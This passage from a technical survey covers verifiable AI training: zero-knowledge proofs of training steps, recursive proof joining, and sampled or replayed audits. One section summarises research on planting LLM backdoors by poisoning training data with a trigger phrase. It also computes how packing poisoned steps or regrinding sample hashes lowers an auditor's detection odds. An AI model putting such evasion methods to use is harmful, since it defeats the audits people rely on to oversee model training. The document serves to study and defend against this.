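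The network was much simpler than a language model, since it had no attention or softmax. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen, a system that also keeps a running proof of the whole training run, takes about 15 minutes to prove each update for a different image network.

### VeriLoRA: fine-tuning steps of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters

Liao and colleagues' system, now called VeriLoRA, proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning. Training only the small added matrices simplifies the update, but the prover still has to run the example forward through the whole model and propagate the gradients back through its layers.

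Liao and colleagues tested six models on one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each batch contained a single example, and training changed only the matrices added to one part of the attention operation. Proving a step took between 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, so the total for OPT-13B was more than 13 minutes.

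Checking a proof took less than four seconds. The commitments for one step took up 136 to 233 megabytes, so a verifier would need at least 1.3 terabytes to store them for 10,000 steps. The prover used 2.6 to 3.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fit on one GPU only because the software processed the layers one at a time.

The system uses the simplest optimizer, which keeps no memory of past steps. Each layer of these models adds its input to its output, so part of the gradient should pass straight back along this connection, but the published formula for the gradient across the second half of a layer has no term for it. If the software follows this formula, a valid proof certifies a different update from that of ordinary fine-tuning.

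### Where the time and memory go

Xia, Xu and Wang ran VeriLoRA's public code again in 2026, with inputs of different lengths. (Wang is also one of VeriLoRA's developers, so this was not a fully independent test.) They obtained these results on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Tokens | Proving time | Checking time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 64 | 38 seconds | 11.6 seconds | 13.6 GB |
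| 7 billion parameters | 512 | 76 seconds | 17.7 seconds | 18.5 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 2,048 | 253 seconds | 39.7 seconds | 39.9 GB |
| 13 billion parameters | 64 | 45 seconds | 12.8 seconds | 20.6 GB |
| 13 billion parameters | 512 | 95 seconds | 20.2 seconds | 27.2 GB |
| 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 327 seconds | 46.9 seconds | 56.2 GB |

The 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU. Xia, Xu and Wang conclude that a GPU proving larger models runs out of memory before the time spent moving data becomes a serious problem. In their measurements, moving data took at most 8 percent of the proving time.

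For the 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every input length. Opening the commitments to intermediate values took 6.2 seconds with 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds with 2,048. Lookups accounted for 27 to 39 percent of the total. The prover can reuse its commitments to the base model because LoRA never changes those weights. In full training, every weight can change at each step, so the prover would have to commit to all of them again.

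Checking the proof took much longer than the four seconds that Liao and colleagues reported. It probably takes longer than an ordinary training step, so a verifier who has the data and weights would save time by rerunning the step. A proof of a single step is therefore useful mainly when the developer wants to keep the data or weights secret.

Xia, Xu and Wang say that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Their measurements with the 7-billion-parameter model give higher ratios, from 5,000 with 64 tokens to 11,100 with 2,048. The highest ratio comes from a 253-second proof and implies that the ordinary step took 23 milliseconds, which is too fast for the full model. An A100 at maximum speed would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone and about 180 for the whole step. If the 253 seconds cover the whole model, the ratio is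 at most about 1,400.

Proving is slow partly because elliptic-curve provers mostly leave idle the GPU units built for multiplying matrices. Those units handle 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while the provers work with numbers of about 256 bits. Xia, Xu and Wang tried four software changes meant to speed up zkLLM, a related system that proves a model's forward pass. Some helped and others hurt, and the proving time went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Specialized chips might do better, but of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been evaluated on neural networks, and none on a language model.

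The researchers also found a security problem in the version of zkLLM's code they used. When they changed only the weights, the proofs still passed because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. They attribute this to the code, but a verifier using it would have no assurance about which model the developer had run.

### Whole numbers and floating point

All these systems prove a whole-number version of a training step. GPUs normally run that step in 16-bit floating point, so the proved weights can differ slightly from the GPU's. VeriLoRA scales and rounds the numbers, then recomputes the step in a finite field, the number system the proof uses. Liang and colleagues similarly use a whole-number copy of the finished model. They leave out the backward pass because proving it takes too much computation.

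Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the GPU's floating-point operations directly. A common format for training is BF16, which keeps eight significant binary digits. In this format, 1.0078125 is stored as the whole number 129 with an exponent that says to divide by 128. Suppose the GPU squares this number and adds the result to a running total of 1,024, which it keeps in 32-bit format with 24 binary digits. The proof can treat this as a calculation with whole numbers:

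- The product is 129 × 129 = 16,641, in units of 1/16,384.
- In the same units, 1,024 is 16,777,216, so the new total is 16,793,857.
- This total needs 25 binary digits, so the GPU has to halve it and round the result, 8,396,928.5.
- The standard rule for ties is to choose the even number, which is 8,396,928.

The prover supplies the rounded total and the remainder. The proof checks that 2 × 8,396,928 + 1 = 16,793,857, that the remainder is in range, and that the rounding followed the rule. Each check consists of one or more constraints, the equations that make up the proof.

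Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition would take about 90 constraints, with 30 to 50 for the product and 40 to 60 for the sum. They give a possible range of 50 to 150, and nobody has measured the number for a finished design. Without a special circuit for floating point, a zkVM would need about 1,000 processor instructions to imitate the same operation. The 90-constraint estimate assumes that the GPU adds products one at a time with standard rounding, but the matrix units in real GPUs add them in groups.

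The larger problem is that ordinary sumcheck no longer works with floating point. It relies on a sum staying the same when the terms are multiplied by random numbers and regrouped. Regrouping floating-point terms changes the rounding, so the check would reject honest results.

One matrix product in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model multiplies a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. If the entries were whole numbers, sumcheck would process about 335 million of them, but proving every floating-point operation would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore plan to check only a random sample of each product's entries.

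Their paper states that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. Its detailed description of the open problem shows that this means a proof in native floating point whose gradients match the GPU's bit for bit. The claim is therefore consistent with the two results the paper mentions, since both used integer arithmetic. zkDL proved training for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and VeriLoRA proved fine-tuning steps for a model with 13 billion.

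### Allowing small errors in the proof itself

Another option is to prove that a result is close to the exact answer, without requiring a particular rounding. Adding a tolerance to ordinary sumcheck isn't enough. In the earlier example, the false polynomial differed from the true one by 6t. In whole numbers, the verifier detects the difference unless t is exactly 0. If the verifier used real numbers and accepted errors of up to 0.1, the false polynomial would pass whenever t was between −1/60 and 1/60. With several rounds, a dishonest prover could reduce the error a little in each one.

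*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that prevents this. Honest results with errors below a small limit always pass, and any result with an error above a larger limit fails with high probability. The verifier chooses its random numbers from evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, which makes it possible to bound how much an error shrinks. The protocol sets the tolerance for each layer by working backward from the inputs, so that a large error in the output remains detectable through every layer.

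The protocol covers only additions and multiplications, so non-linear functions would need approximations or a separate method. Das and colleagues show that a precision roughly proportional to the number of layers is sufficient. BF16's eight binary digits are unlikely to be enough for a deep network. Their result is mathematical, and they report no measured proving times for a neural network.

### The cost compared with Bitcoin's headers

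The same kind of estimate works for Bitcoin's header chain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one run of SHA-256's inner function at about 7,500 constraints. Each header needs three runs, so the hashing for 900,000 headers takes

900,000 × 3 × 7,500 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰ constraints

The 405-billion-parameter Llama model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so proving all of them takes

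3.8 × 10²⁵ / 2 × 90 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ constraints

The training run would need about 8 × 10¹⁶ times as many constraints as the headers, entirely because it involves far more operations. Each operation, a multiplication and an addition, needs only about an eightieth as many constraints as one run of SHA-256's inner function.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove about a million constraints per second, though they warn that this may be optimistic. At that speed, one GPU would prove the headers' hashes in under six hours, roughly as long as StarkWare's actual proof took. Proving the training run would take about 54 trillion GPU-years.

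Training in whole numbers would let the prover use sumcheck and greatly reduce the cost of proving. But if proving every step took a thousand times as much GPU time as the step itself, as Xia, Xu and Wang report for VeriLoRA, a training run that cost $60 million to $120 million would cost $60 billion to $120 billion to prove.

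## Joining step proofs into one proof of the whole run

Separate proofs of every step would leave the verifier with too much to check. VeriLoRA's commitments alone total more than a terabyte for 10,000 fine-tuning steps, and the verifier would also have to compare the end of each step with the start of the next. Recursion, which Bitcoin's header proofs already use, moves this work to the prover.

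### Incrementally verifiable computation

*Incrementally Verifiable Computation* (Valiant, 2008) introduces the idea with a story about a computation that takes humanity many generations. Each generation computes until it dies, then hands the next one the current state and a proof that the state is right. Without the proof, the heirs might abandon the project because they couldn't trust the state. The proof has to stay short, or later generations would spend their lives checking it.

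Short proofs already existed, but making one took memory that grew with the length of the computation. Valiant's solution merges proofs as the computation runs. Given one proof that the computation leads from state c₀ to c₁ and another that it leads from c₁ to c₂, the prover makes a third proof, no longer than either, that it has seen two convincing proofs.

For training, the simplest version is a chain. The proof πₜ for step t establishes that the prover knows a state Sₜ₋₁, a batch Bₜ and an earlier proof πₜ₋₁ such that:

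- Sₜ = F(Sₜ₋₁, Bₜ).
- The checking program accepts πₜ₋₁ as a proof that t − 1 steps lead from S₀ to Sₜ₋₁.

The first step has no earlier proof and must start from the committed initial state. Each later proof also verifies the one before it, so anyone who checks the proof for step 10,000 gets assurance about all 10,000 steps. The proofs don't grow, because verifying the previous proof takes the same amount of work at every step.

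The prover must know an earlier proof; it isn't enough for one to exist. Many strings would pass as proofs of false statements, and the system is secure only because nobody can find them. Cryptographers define "know" using an extractor, a procedure that can recover the hidden input from any prover who convinces the verifier. Applying the extractor to the last proof recovers the one before it, and repeating this leads back to the first step.

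Each round of extraction can multiply the work. If every round doubled it, a chain of 10,000 proofs would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the security argument would be worthless. A tree that joins the same proofs in pairs has only 14 levels, so the work would grow by a factor of 16,384. People who build long chains generally assume that no attack can exploit the chain's length.

Security arguments for short non-interactive proofs usually treat the hash function as perfectly random. But a recursive prover has to prove a run of the checking program, which must contain a real hash function written out as code. Valiant therefore also had to assume that the system stays secure when a real hash function replaces the random one.

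### Folding

Proving a run of the checking program at every step takes a lot of computation. *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla) avoids most of it by folding, which means combining the equations of two steps before proving either.

Suppose that a step consists of a single multiplication, a × b = c. The first step is 2 × 3 = 6 and the second is 4 × 5 = 20. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and the prover adds ten times the second step's numbers to the first's:

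a = 42, b = 53, c = 206

But 42 × 53 is 2,226, because multiplying the sums also produces mixed terms. Nova therefore uses a looser equation with two extra numbers:

a × b = u × c + e

An ordinary multiplication has u = 1 and e = 0. Folding adds ten times the second u to the first, so u = 1 + 10 × 1 = 11. The prover calculates the correction for the mixed terms, 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 − 6 − 20 = −4, and commits to it before learning that the random number is 10. Then e = 10 × (−4) = −40. The folded equation holds because 11 × 206 − 40 = 2,226.

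If the second step had been the false 4 × 5 = 21, c would be 216 and e would have to be −150 for the equation to hold. To get that value, the prover would have had to commit to −15, which works only if the random number turns out to be 10.

A real step has a long list of such equations. The prover commits to its numbers with a scheme like Hyrax, which lets anyone combine commitments without opening them. Each new step's equations include a check that the prover folded the previous step correctly. This check adds about 20,000 constraints, less than a hundredth of the number needed to check a full proof from a comparable system without a secret setup. At the end of the run, the prover turns the one remaining set of equations into a proof of 8 to 9 kilobytes.

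On a 16-core machine, with about a million constraints per step, Nova took roughly one second to fold each step and 25 seconds to produce the final proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one training step of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model needs 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints, even when the proof checks only a sample of each matrix product. Folding that step at Nova's speed would take about 300 days. The prover must also carry the folded numbers from step to step, and at 32 bytes each they would fill about 830 terabytes.

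Folding can also help within a step. *ZKTorch* (2025) uses a related method, accumulation, to combine the many small proofs for the separate operations in a model's forward pass.

### Joining segments in a tree

As with Bitcoin's headers, many machines can work in parallel and join their proofs in pairs. For training, each machine has to start from a checkpoint that the developer has committed to.

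The toy model y = wx can serve as an example again. It starts at w = 0 and goes through the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) twice, with a step size of 0.1 and weights rounded down to hundredths. Each segment here is one step long, though a real one might cover hundreds:

| Segment | Steps done before and after | Weight at the start | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
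| C | 2 and 3 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| D | 3 and 4 | 0.84 | 1.10 |

To join A and B, the prover runs a program that does the following, and proves that run:

- It checks both proofs, and checks that each is about a permitted program.
- It checks that both have the same data root and settings.
- It checks that A's end state, one step and a weight of 0.20, equals B's start state.
- It outputs A's start state and B's end state.

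The result is a proof that two steps lead from 0 to 0.72. Joining C and D at 0.84 gives a proof that two steps lead from 0.72 to 1.10. The last join checks that the first proof ends where the second starts, at 0.72, and gives a proof that four steps lead from 0 to 1.10. The verifier checks this one proof and compares its start and end with the committed starting weights and the released model.

Suppose the developer secretly trains on undeclared data between B and C, which moves the weight from 0.72 to 5. Segment C then takes the weight from 5 to 4.70, and segment D takes it from 4.70 to 3.42. Both proofs are valid, and they join successfully. Only the last join fails, because segment B ends at 0.72 and segment C starts at 5. Like Hazync's proofs of single Bitcoin blocks, which Defenwcyke calls conditional statements, every segment proof except the first depends on the state before it. A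 developer who shows an auditor a valid proof of the last thousand steps has therefore not shown how the model reached the state from which those steps began.

A tree over 10,000 segments needs 9,999 joins, in 14 rounds. The developer can start joining before the run ends. Hazync extends its main proof with segments that other machines have finished, and the same method would give the developer a valid proof of the run so far at any time.

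The segment proofs are also worth keeping after they are joined. An early version of Hazync threw them away, which left 800 blocks without proofs of their own. An auditor with questions about one part of a training run would want the proof of that part.

### Kaizen and SUMMER

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves each iteration of gradient descent with sumcheck, then combines that proof recursively with the proof of all earlier iterations. After every iteration, the developer has a commitment to the current model and a proof of the training up to that point, so they don't have to decide in advance how long to train.

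Recursion is awkward for sumcheck proofs because the checking program also has to check openings of polynomial commitments, which takes many constraints. Kaizen uses commitments whose openings the prover can aggregate, which reduces this work. Kaizen took 22 minutes per iteration to prove the training of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per batch. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, however many iterations it covered.

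Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs, which implies that the generic method takes almost 16 hours per iteration. Kaizen also needed at least 224 times less additional memory. Liang and colleagues give a figure of 15 minutes for the same network, which probably comes from a later version of the Kaizen paper.

One epoch over a dataset of 50,000 images, at 16 images per batch, takes 3,125 iterations. At 22 minutes each, proving them one after another would take 48 days.

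*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of recurrent networks, which process a text one piece at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each position to the next. The same weights apply at every position, so the gradient for each weight sums contributions from the whole text. The proof therefore has to cover the backward pass through all positions. It uses lookup tables for functions such as softmax.

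SUMMER uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs of successive steps. It also composes the sumcheck and lookup proofs recursively, because a Merkle tree alone would only commit to the list of proofs. For a character-level network with 12 million parameters, proving took 70.1 seconds per iteration, 8.5 times faster than the researchers' baseline for incrementally verifiable computation. The proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to check. At that rate, proving 10,000 iterations would take about eight days.

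SUMMER's shorter proving time doesn't show that its method is 19 times faster than Kaizen's. The two networks have about the same number of parameters but do different amounts of arithmetic. An image network like VGG-11 applies the same small filters at many places in every image, so it performs many operations per parameter.

### Recursion shortens the checking, not the proving

The verifier can check a proof from either system in a fraction of a second, but the prover must still prove every step. Joining the proofs takes little work by comparison. At the three seconds per proof that StarkWare reports for its own system, 9,999 joins would take one laptop about eight hours, while proving 10,000 iterations with Kaizen would take five months. A tree lets many machines work in parallel, but the total work stays the same or grows slightly.

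*vApps* (2025), which describes a toolkit for blockchain programs, reports that recursion made proofs up to 230 times smaller. Proving became faster through the use of graphics processors, which raised throughput up to 30 times, and special circuits for common operations.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues discuss a recursive proof of every step as a possible upgrade to their design, which proves only some steps. They estimate that proving one full step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, more than ten times the cost of the training. The final proof would be only about 200 kilobytes and would cover every step, but it would still check only a sample of the operations within each one.

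### What crosses a join

Two header proofs can be joined if about 150 bytes of state match, or a few hundred if the state includes the roots of the header tree. The state of a 405-billion-parameter model includes about 810 gigabytes of weights. The Adam optimizer keeps two more numbers per weight, which add 3.2 terabytes at four bytes each.

The program that joins two segments only compares the 32-byte hashes of the two states, so it never handles all this data. The segment proofs are harder, because they have to show that each hash was computed from the weights they used. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, so hashing 810 gigabytes takes 12.7 billion runs of its compression function. At 7,500 constraints per run and a million constraints per second, one GPU would need three years to prove a single hash of the weights.

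Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, which needs only about 75 constraints per call. If each call takes in as many bytes, the three years fall to 11 days. Repeating this for 100,000 steps would still take 26 million GPU-hours, compared with about ten million for the training itself. Hashing the weights only once every 100 steps would cut this time to a hundredth, but each proof would then have to cover 100 steps.

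Their design avoids hashing the whole state inside the proof. The GPUs compute the hashes during training, and the proof opens only a sample of the entries. Systems based on sumcheck can link steps by using the polynomial commitment to the weights at the end of one step as the commitment at the start of the next. The prover still has to make a new commitment whenever the weights change.

Each step must also start with the optimizer state that the previous step ended with, or a developer could use the momentum trick at every boundary between steps. In their main description, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues derive the hash of the new weights from the hashes of the old weights and the gradient, which would not be enough for Adam. Their formal definition corrects this by including the optimizer state in each step's commitment.

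The size of the state also limits who can help prove the run. A volunteer who proves an early Bitcoin block for Hazync usually downloads about four kilobytes, but a machine that proves a training segment has to load several terabytes before it can start, and the developer has to trust the machine's owner with the weights.

### When the code changes during a run

The program's hash ties each proof to one program. The verifier needs to know which program the hash identifies, and usually finds out by compiling the published source code and comparing hashes. An ordinary compilation of Hazync gives a different hash on every machine because the compiled file contains the names of local folders. Defenwcyke supplies a standardized build environment to prevent this.

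Some changes to the training code don't affect the proof. A learning rate that falls on a planned schedule is already part of the settings, and a faster GPU program that returns exactly the same bits doesn't change the transition rule. But a design that proves the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic has to fix many technical details. The specification of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues names the GPU model, the version of the attention software, the algorithm for matrix products and the order of additions. The developer commits to this specification before training, so a routine software upgrade halfway through could make every later step unprovable.

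The developer could instead declare a change of program. Suppose the toy run uses one program for segments A and B and a corrected one for C and D. The program that joins the two halves would then have to accept both programs' hashes and include them in its output, along with the step where the change happened. The verifier could inspect the corrected program and decide whether to accept it.

Some changes also alter the form of the state. A new optimizer may need to store values that the old one didn't, and a wider network needs additional weights. Converting the old state to the new one then needs its own rule and proof. Without them, the developer could replace the weights during the conversion, and the proofs of the steps before and after it would still be valid.

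Nova requires every step to use the same equations. If a run switches between two training rules, those equations must contain both, and the prover must do the work for both at every step. *HyperNova* limits the work at each step to the rule that step uses. It can also fold several sets of equations at once, which suits joining proofs in a tree.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the number of program changes by using one public checking program for all models. The program takes the training specification as a hidden input, so a new architecture changes only the specification. To declare a switch to a new specification, the developer would publish its hash. But because specifications stay secret, the auditor would learn that the procedure changed but not how.

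An error in the checking program is more serious, because it casts doubt on all the proofs made with it. The developer then has to correct the program and prove the run again from the saved checkpoints, data and settings. Defenwcyke has put off large-scale proving of Bitcoin's history for this reason, and wants outsiders to review the program first. A model developer who also waits has to keep everything needed to replay the run until the program is ready.

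## Cheaper checks: testing sampled steps or the finished model

Proving every step of a large run would cost far more than the run itself, but a verifier who accepts some risk of missing a false step can ask for proofs of only a random sample. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a cost of $14,000 per step for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so proving 1 percent of 100,000 steps would cost $14 million. Repeating those steps on GPUs without proving them would add only about 1 percent to the training cost. A verifier can instead ask for a proof about the finished model.

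### Sampling block headers

Sampling works very well for block headers. Bünz, Kiffer and colleagues, in *FlyClient*, describe a light client that checks a few hundred headers instead of all of them. For a chain of seven million Ethereum blocks, it downloads 524 kilobytes instead of 3.5 gigabytes (Ethereum still used proof of work at the time). The check has three steps:

- The prover sends its latest header, which contains the root of a Merkle tree over all earlier headers. This commits the prover to one whole chain.
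- The client picks earlier headers at random, with more of them near the end of the chain.
- For each one, the prover sends the header and a Merkle proof of its position. If any header has no valid proof of work, the client rejects the chain.

Suppose a forger with half the honest miners' computing power wants to replace the last 1,000 blocks. While the honest miners find 1,000 blocks, the forger finds about 500, so the other 500 headers have to be fakes. A random header from that stretch is a fake half the time, so the chance that 20 samples all miss the fakes is less than one in a million.

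The client doesn't know where a forgery begins, so it has to spread its samples over the whole chain. Perazzo and Capecchi (2026), in *Catching the Fly*, give a formula for the number of samples. It implies that one random sample exposes a forger with a probability of at least

1 / log_c δ

where c is the forger's computing power as a fraction of the honest miners', and δ is the share of the chain's work that the client checks in full at the end. Take 900,000 headers of equal difficulty, a client that checks the last 100 in full, and c = 1/2. The probability is then 1 / log₂ 9,000, or 7.6 percent, and 438 samples reduce the forger's chance to 2⁻⁵⁰.

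Bitcoin's headers do not contain the tree root that FlyClient needs, so Bitcoin would have to change its rules to support FlyClient. The cryptocurrency Zcash made that change in 2020. Perazzo and Capecchi wrote the first program that produces FlyClient proofs for Zcash. They calculate that matching the computing power of the whole Zcash network costs about $20,000 an hour, so a forger would spend about $20,800 to produce 50 valid blocks.

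FlyClient works because valid headers take a lot of computation to produce. A forger without enough computing power has to fake a large share of the chain, so random checks are likely to find a fake header. Nothing similar forces a dishonest developer to falsify a large share of a training run. The developer can carry out 99,999 steps honestly and falsify one, which a small random sample would probably miss.

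### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose a verifier checks each training step with probability p, independently of the others, and that a check always exposes a bad step. One bad step escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are m bad steps, they all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, so the verifier catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

| Bad steps | Chance of catching one at p = 1% | Chance of catching one at p = 10% |
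|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 460 | 99% | practically 100% |

The length of the run does not appear in the formula. If the verifier instead makes a fixed number of checks, the chance of finding a bad step depends on the share of steps that are bad. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) gives the example of 100,000 proofs of which 30,000 are false, where 14 random checks find a false one more than 99 percent of the time. If only ten of the 100,000 were false, the same 14 checks would find one 0.14 percent of the time. Balan and colleagues mention two early systems for proving outsourced training, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that have this weakness because they produce proofs only for randomly chosen parts of the training.

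A STARK's verifier can also check only a few random points, but this works only because the polynomial encoding spreads any error across most of the points it could pick. A training record has no such encoding, so a bad step makes the record wrong in only one place.

Sampling is therefore good evidence for claims about most of a run, such as that the developer did not skip a tenth of the steps, but weak evidence that every step followed the rule. A developer who trains a model on stolen data elsewhere needs only one false step to put its weights into the declared run, and a verifier who checks 1 percent of the steps has a 1 percent chance of checking that step.

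The developer must also commit to all the steps before anyone chooses the sample. FlyClient can derive the sample from the hash of the latest header, so that one proof serves every client. A forger may then search for a latest header that gives a favorable sample, but each attempt takes the work of mining a block. In the example above, raising the sample from 438 to about 600 makes up for this. A developer who derived the sample from a hash of the training record could change an unimportant detail and hash again with almost no work. Even with 460 bad steps, about a hundred attempts would be enough to find a sample that misses them all. The sample must therefore depend on something outside the developer's control, such as a random number that the auditor reveals after the developer has committed.

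### How little bad data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much harmful text it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed harmful documents into the training data. Each of these documents contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

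The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

If a developer secretly added one of these documents to each of 250 steps, a verifier who checks 1 percent of the steps would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one bad step. Packing 25 documents into each of ten steps would lower that chance to 9.6 percent. However, in smaller experiments that trained a model to switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more documents in total when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that a model has to be trained on the harmful text in a certain number of separate updates, but they don't determine that number. Further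 training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

These figures apply to documents that the developer hides from the record. If someone planted the documents in the committed dataset instead, every step would follow the rule, and even a proof of the whole run would not reveal them.

### Replaying sampled steps

Verifiers can test sampled steps by repeating them, which takes much less computation than proving them. In proof-of-learning, an early scheme of this kind from 2021, the developer saves checkpoints along with the batches and settings used between them, and the verifier repeats selected stretches of training and compares the results. According to Arun and colleagues, the verifier concentrates on stretches where the weights changed most, assuming that honest updates are small. Later work refuted the scheme's security claim. The scheme also requires the developer to save the weights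 very often, which Liu and Sharma consider impractical for large models.

Liu and Sharma's own system, Training Witnesses, records a short sketch of the weights at every step instead. Its principle shows in a row of four weights, for which the system might record two sums:

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ and w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + 4w₄

Changing one or two weights always changes at least one of the sums, but changing three can leave both the same. For example, adding 1, −2 and 1 to the first three weights changes the first sum by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and the second by 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The real system uses random combinations of the weights in each row and then hashes the results. With l combinations per row, a change that leaves the sketch unchanged has to alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. Anyone who has the finished model can compute its sketch and look for it in the record.

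At each step, the system does the following:

- It records the sketch of the weights, a fingerprint of the optimizer memory and a hash of the batch.
- After the update, it records the new sketch and the new fingerprint.
- From the record so far and a secret key, it computes a random number that selects the step for checking with a probability of 1 percent.
- If it selects the step, it repeats the update from the earlier state. It then compares the sketch, the complete optimizer memory and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded results.
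- It signs the entry and replaces the signing key with a new one.

The developer thus commits to the result of a step before learning whether the system will check it. Each run starts with a fresh random number, and an abandoned run counts as a failure, so the developer cannot keep restarting until the sample misses every bad step.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the usual GPU memory. Repeating 1 percent of the steps can explain only a small part of the slowdown, so most of it must come from making the sketches and copying the training state. The relative overhead was lowest when several GPUs shared a run, because the system could copy data while the GPUs waited for one another. An outside verifier can check the finished record on a single processor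 core, reading it from start to end without holding it all in memory.

In tests with substituted, added and omitted training sequences, the system detected bad runs about as often as the sampling formula predicts. The paper's formal guarantee is much weaker. The formula assumes that repeating a bad step always exposes it, but a change to the weights that escapes the sketch is detected only if it includes the one weight chosen for comparison. If the change affects 1 percent of the weights, the chance of catching that step falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. In the worst case the proof allows, the change affects only a few weights in one row of one matrix, and the guarantee is practically useless.

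Such changes may be hard to exploit. Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million parameters and searched for weights that would change its output on chosen text without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every altered model they report, apparently because rounding the weights prevents the changes from cancelling exactly.

A larger concern is that the checks run on the developer's own machines, where a protected program selects the steps, repeats them and signs the results. Liu and Sharma scramble this program's code and assume that the developer can neither extract its keys nor change what it does. Part of the system runs in the same Python interpreter as the developer's code, and they call the protection of that part "best-effort". A developer who obtained the keys could sign a false record of the whole run in which every check appears to have passed.

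The design also allows a zkVM to replace the protected program, so that the verifier would rely on a proof instead. The fast version that Liu and Sharma measured does not use a zkVM. In both versions, the verifier needs the complete starting state, and the system does not establish how the developer obtained that state.

### OVIG: spot checks backed by a deposit

A committee of outsiders can also replay parts of the run, as in *OVIG*, which is meant for a company that pays a provider to train a model. The provider puts down a deposit, trains the model, and publishes commitments to its checkpoints on a blockchain. A random choice made after publication determines which parts the committee will repeat. If any part fails the test, the provider loses its fee and deposit.

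A large enough deposit can make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose a provider could save $10,000 by falsifying ten steps, with a 9.6 percent chance of being caught. Even without counting the lost fee, a deposit of more than about $105,000 makes the expected loss larger than the gain. This deters a provider who falsifies steps to save money, but it may not deter one who wants to plant a backdoor in a bank's model, since the backdoor could be worth much more than any deposit. The scheme assumes that providers act to maximize their payoff and that a majority of the committee is honest.

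To save storage, the provider keeps evidence only at the ends of long intervals. For a model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, intervals of 2,000 steps reduced the stored and transmitted data by a factor of 1,996 compared with keeping evidence at every step. Long intervals can also make bad steps harder to catch. A run of 100,000 steps has 50 such intervals, so a committee that repeats five of them has a 10 percent chance of choosing any particular one. A provider who puts ten bad steps in the same interval therefore faces a 10 percent risk of being caught. If the committee checked 10 percent of the individual steps instead, the risk would be 65 percent.

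### Finding the disputed step

If two parties carry out the whole run, a third can find a single bad step with certainty. In Verde, Arun and colleagues' version of this method, the client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their final results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee, who may be the client, looks for the first step at which the providers' runs differ. Honest providers must get exactly the same bits for this to work, so the team built RepOps.

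Take the toy run of four steps, in which an honest provider's weight goes from 0 to 0.20, 0.72, 0.84 and 1.10. A dishonest provider reports 0, 0.20, 0.72, 0.90 and 1.14. The final weights differ, so the referee asks for the weights in the middle, after two steps. Both providers say 0.72, which means that the error came later. After three steps one says 0.84 and the other 0.90. The referee now has to carry out only the third step, on the example (1, 2):

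0.72 − 0.1 × (0.72 − 2) × 1 = 0.848

Rounded down, this is 0.84, so the second provider is wrong.

Searching 100,000 steps by halving the disputed stretch each round would take 17 rounds. Light clients for lazy blockchains, which order payments before anyone has checked them, use a similar search when two full nodes report different balances. Verde's providers instead send the hashes of many checkpoints at once. With 20 per round, four rounds are enough. The providers have to repeat less than 6 percent of the training to produce the later, more closely spaced checkpoints. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights in the first 20 checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes.

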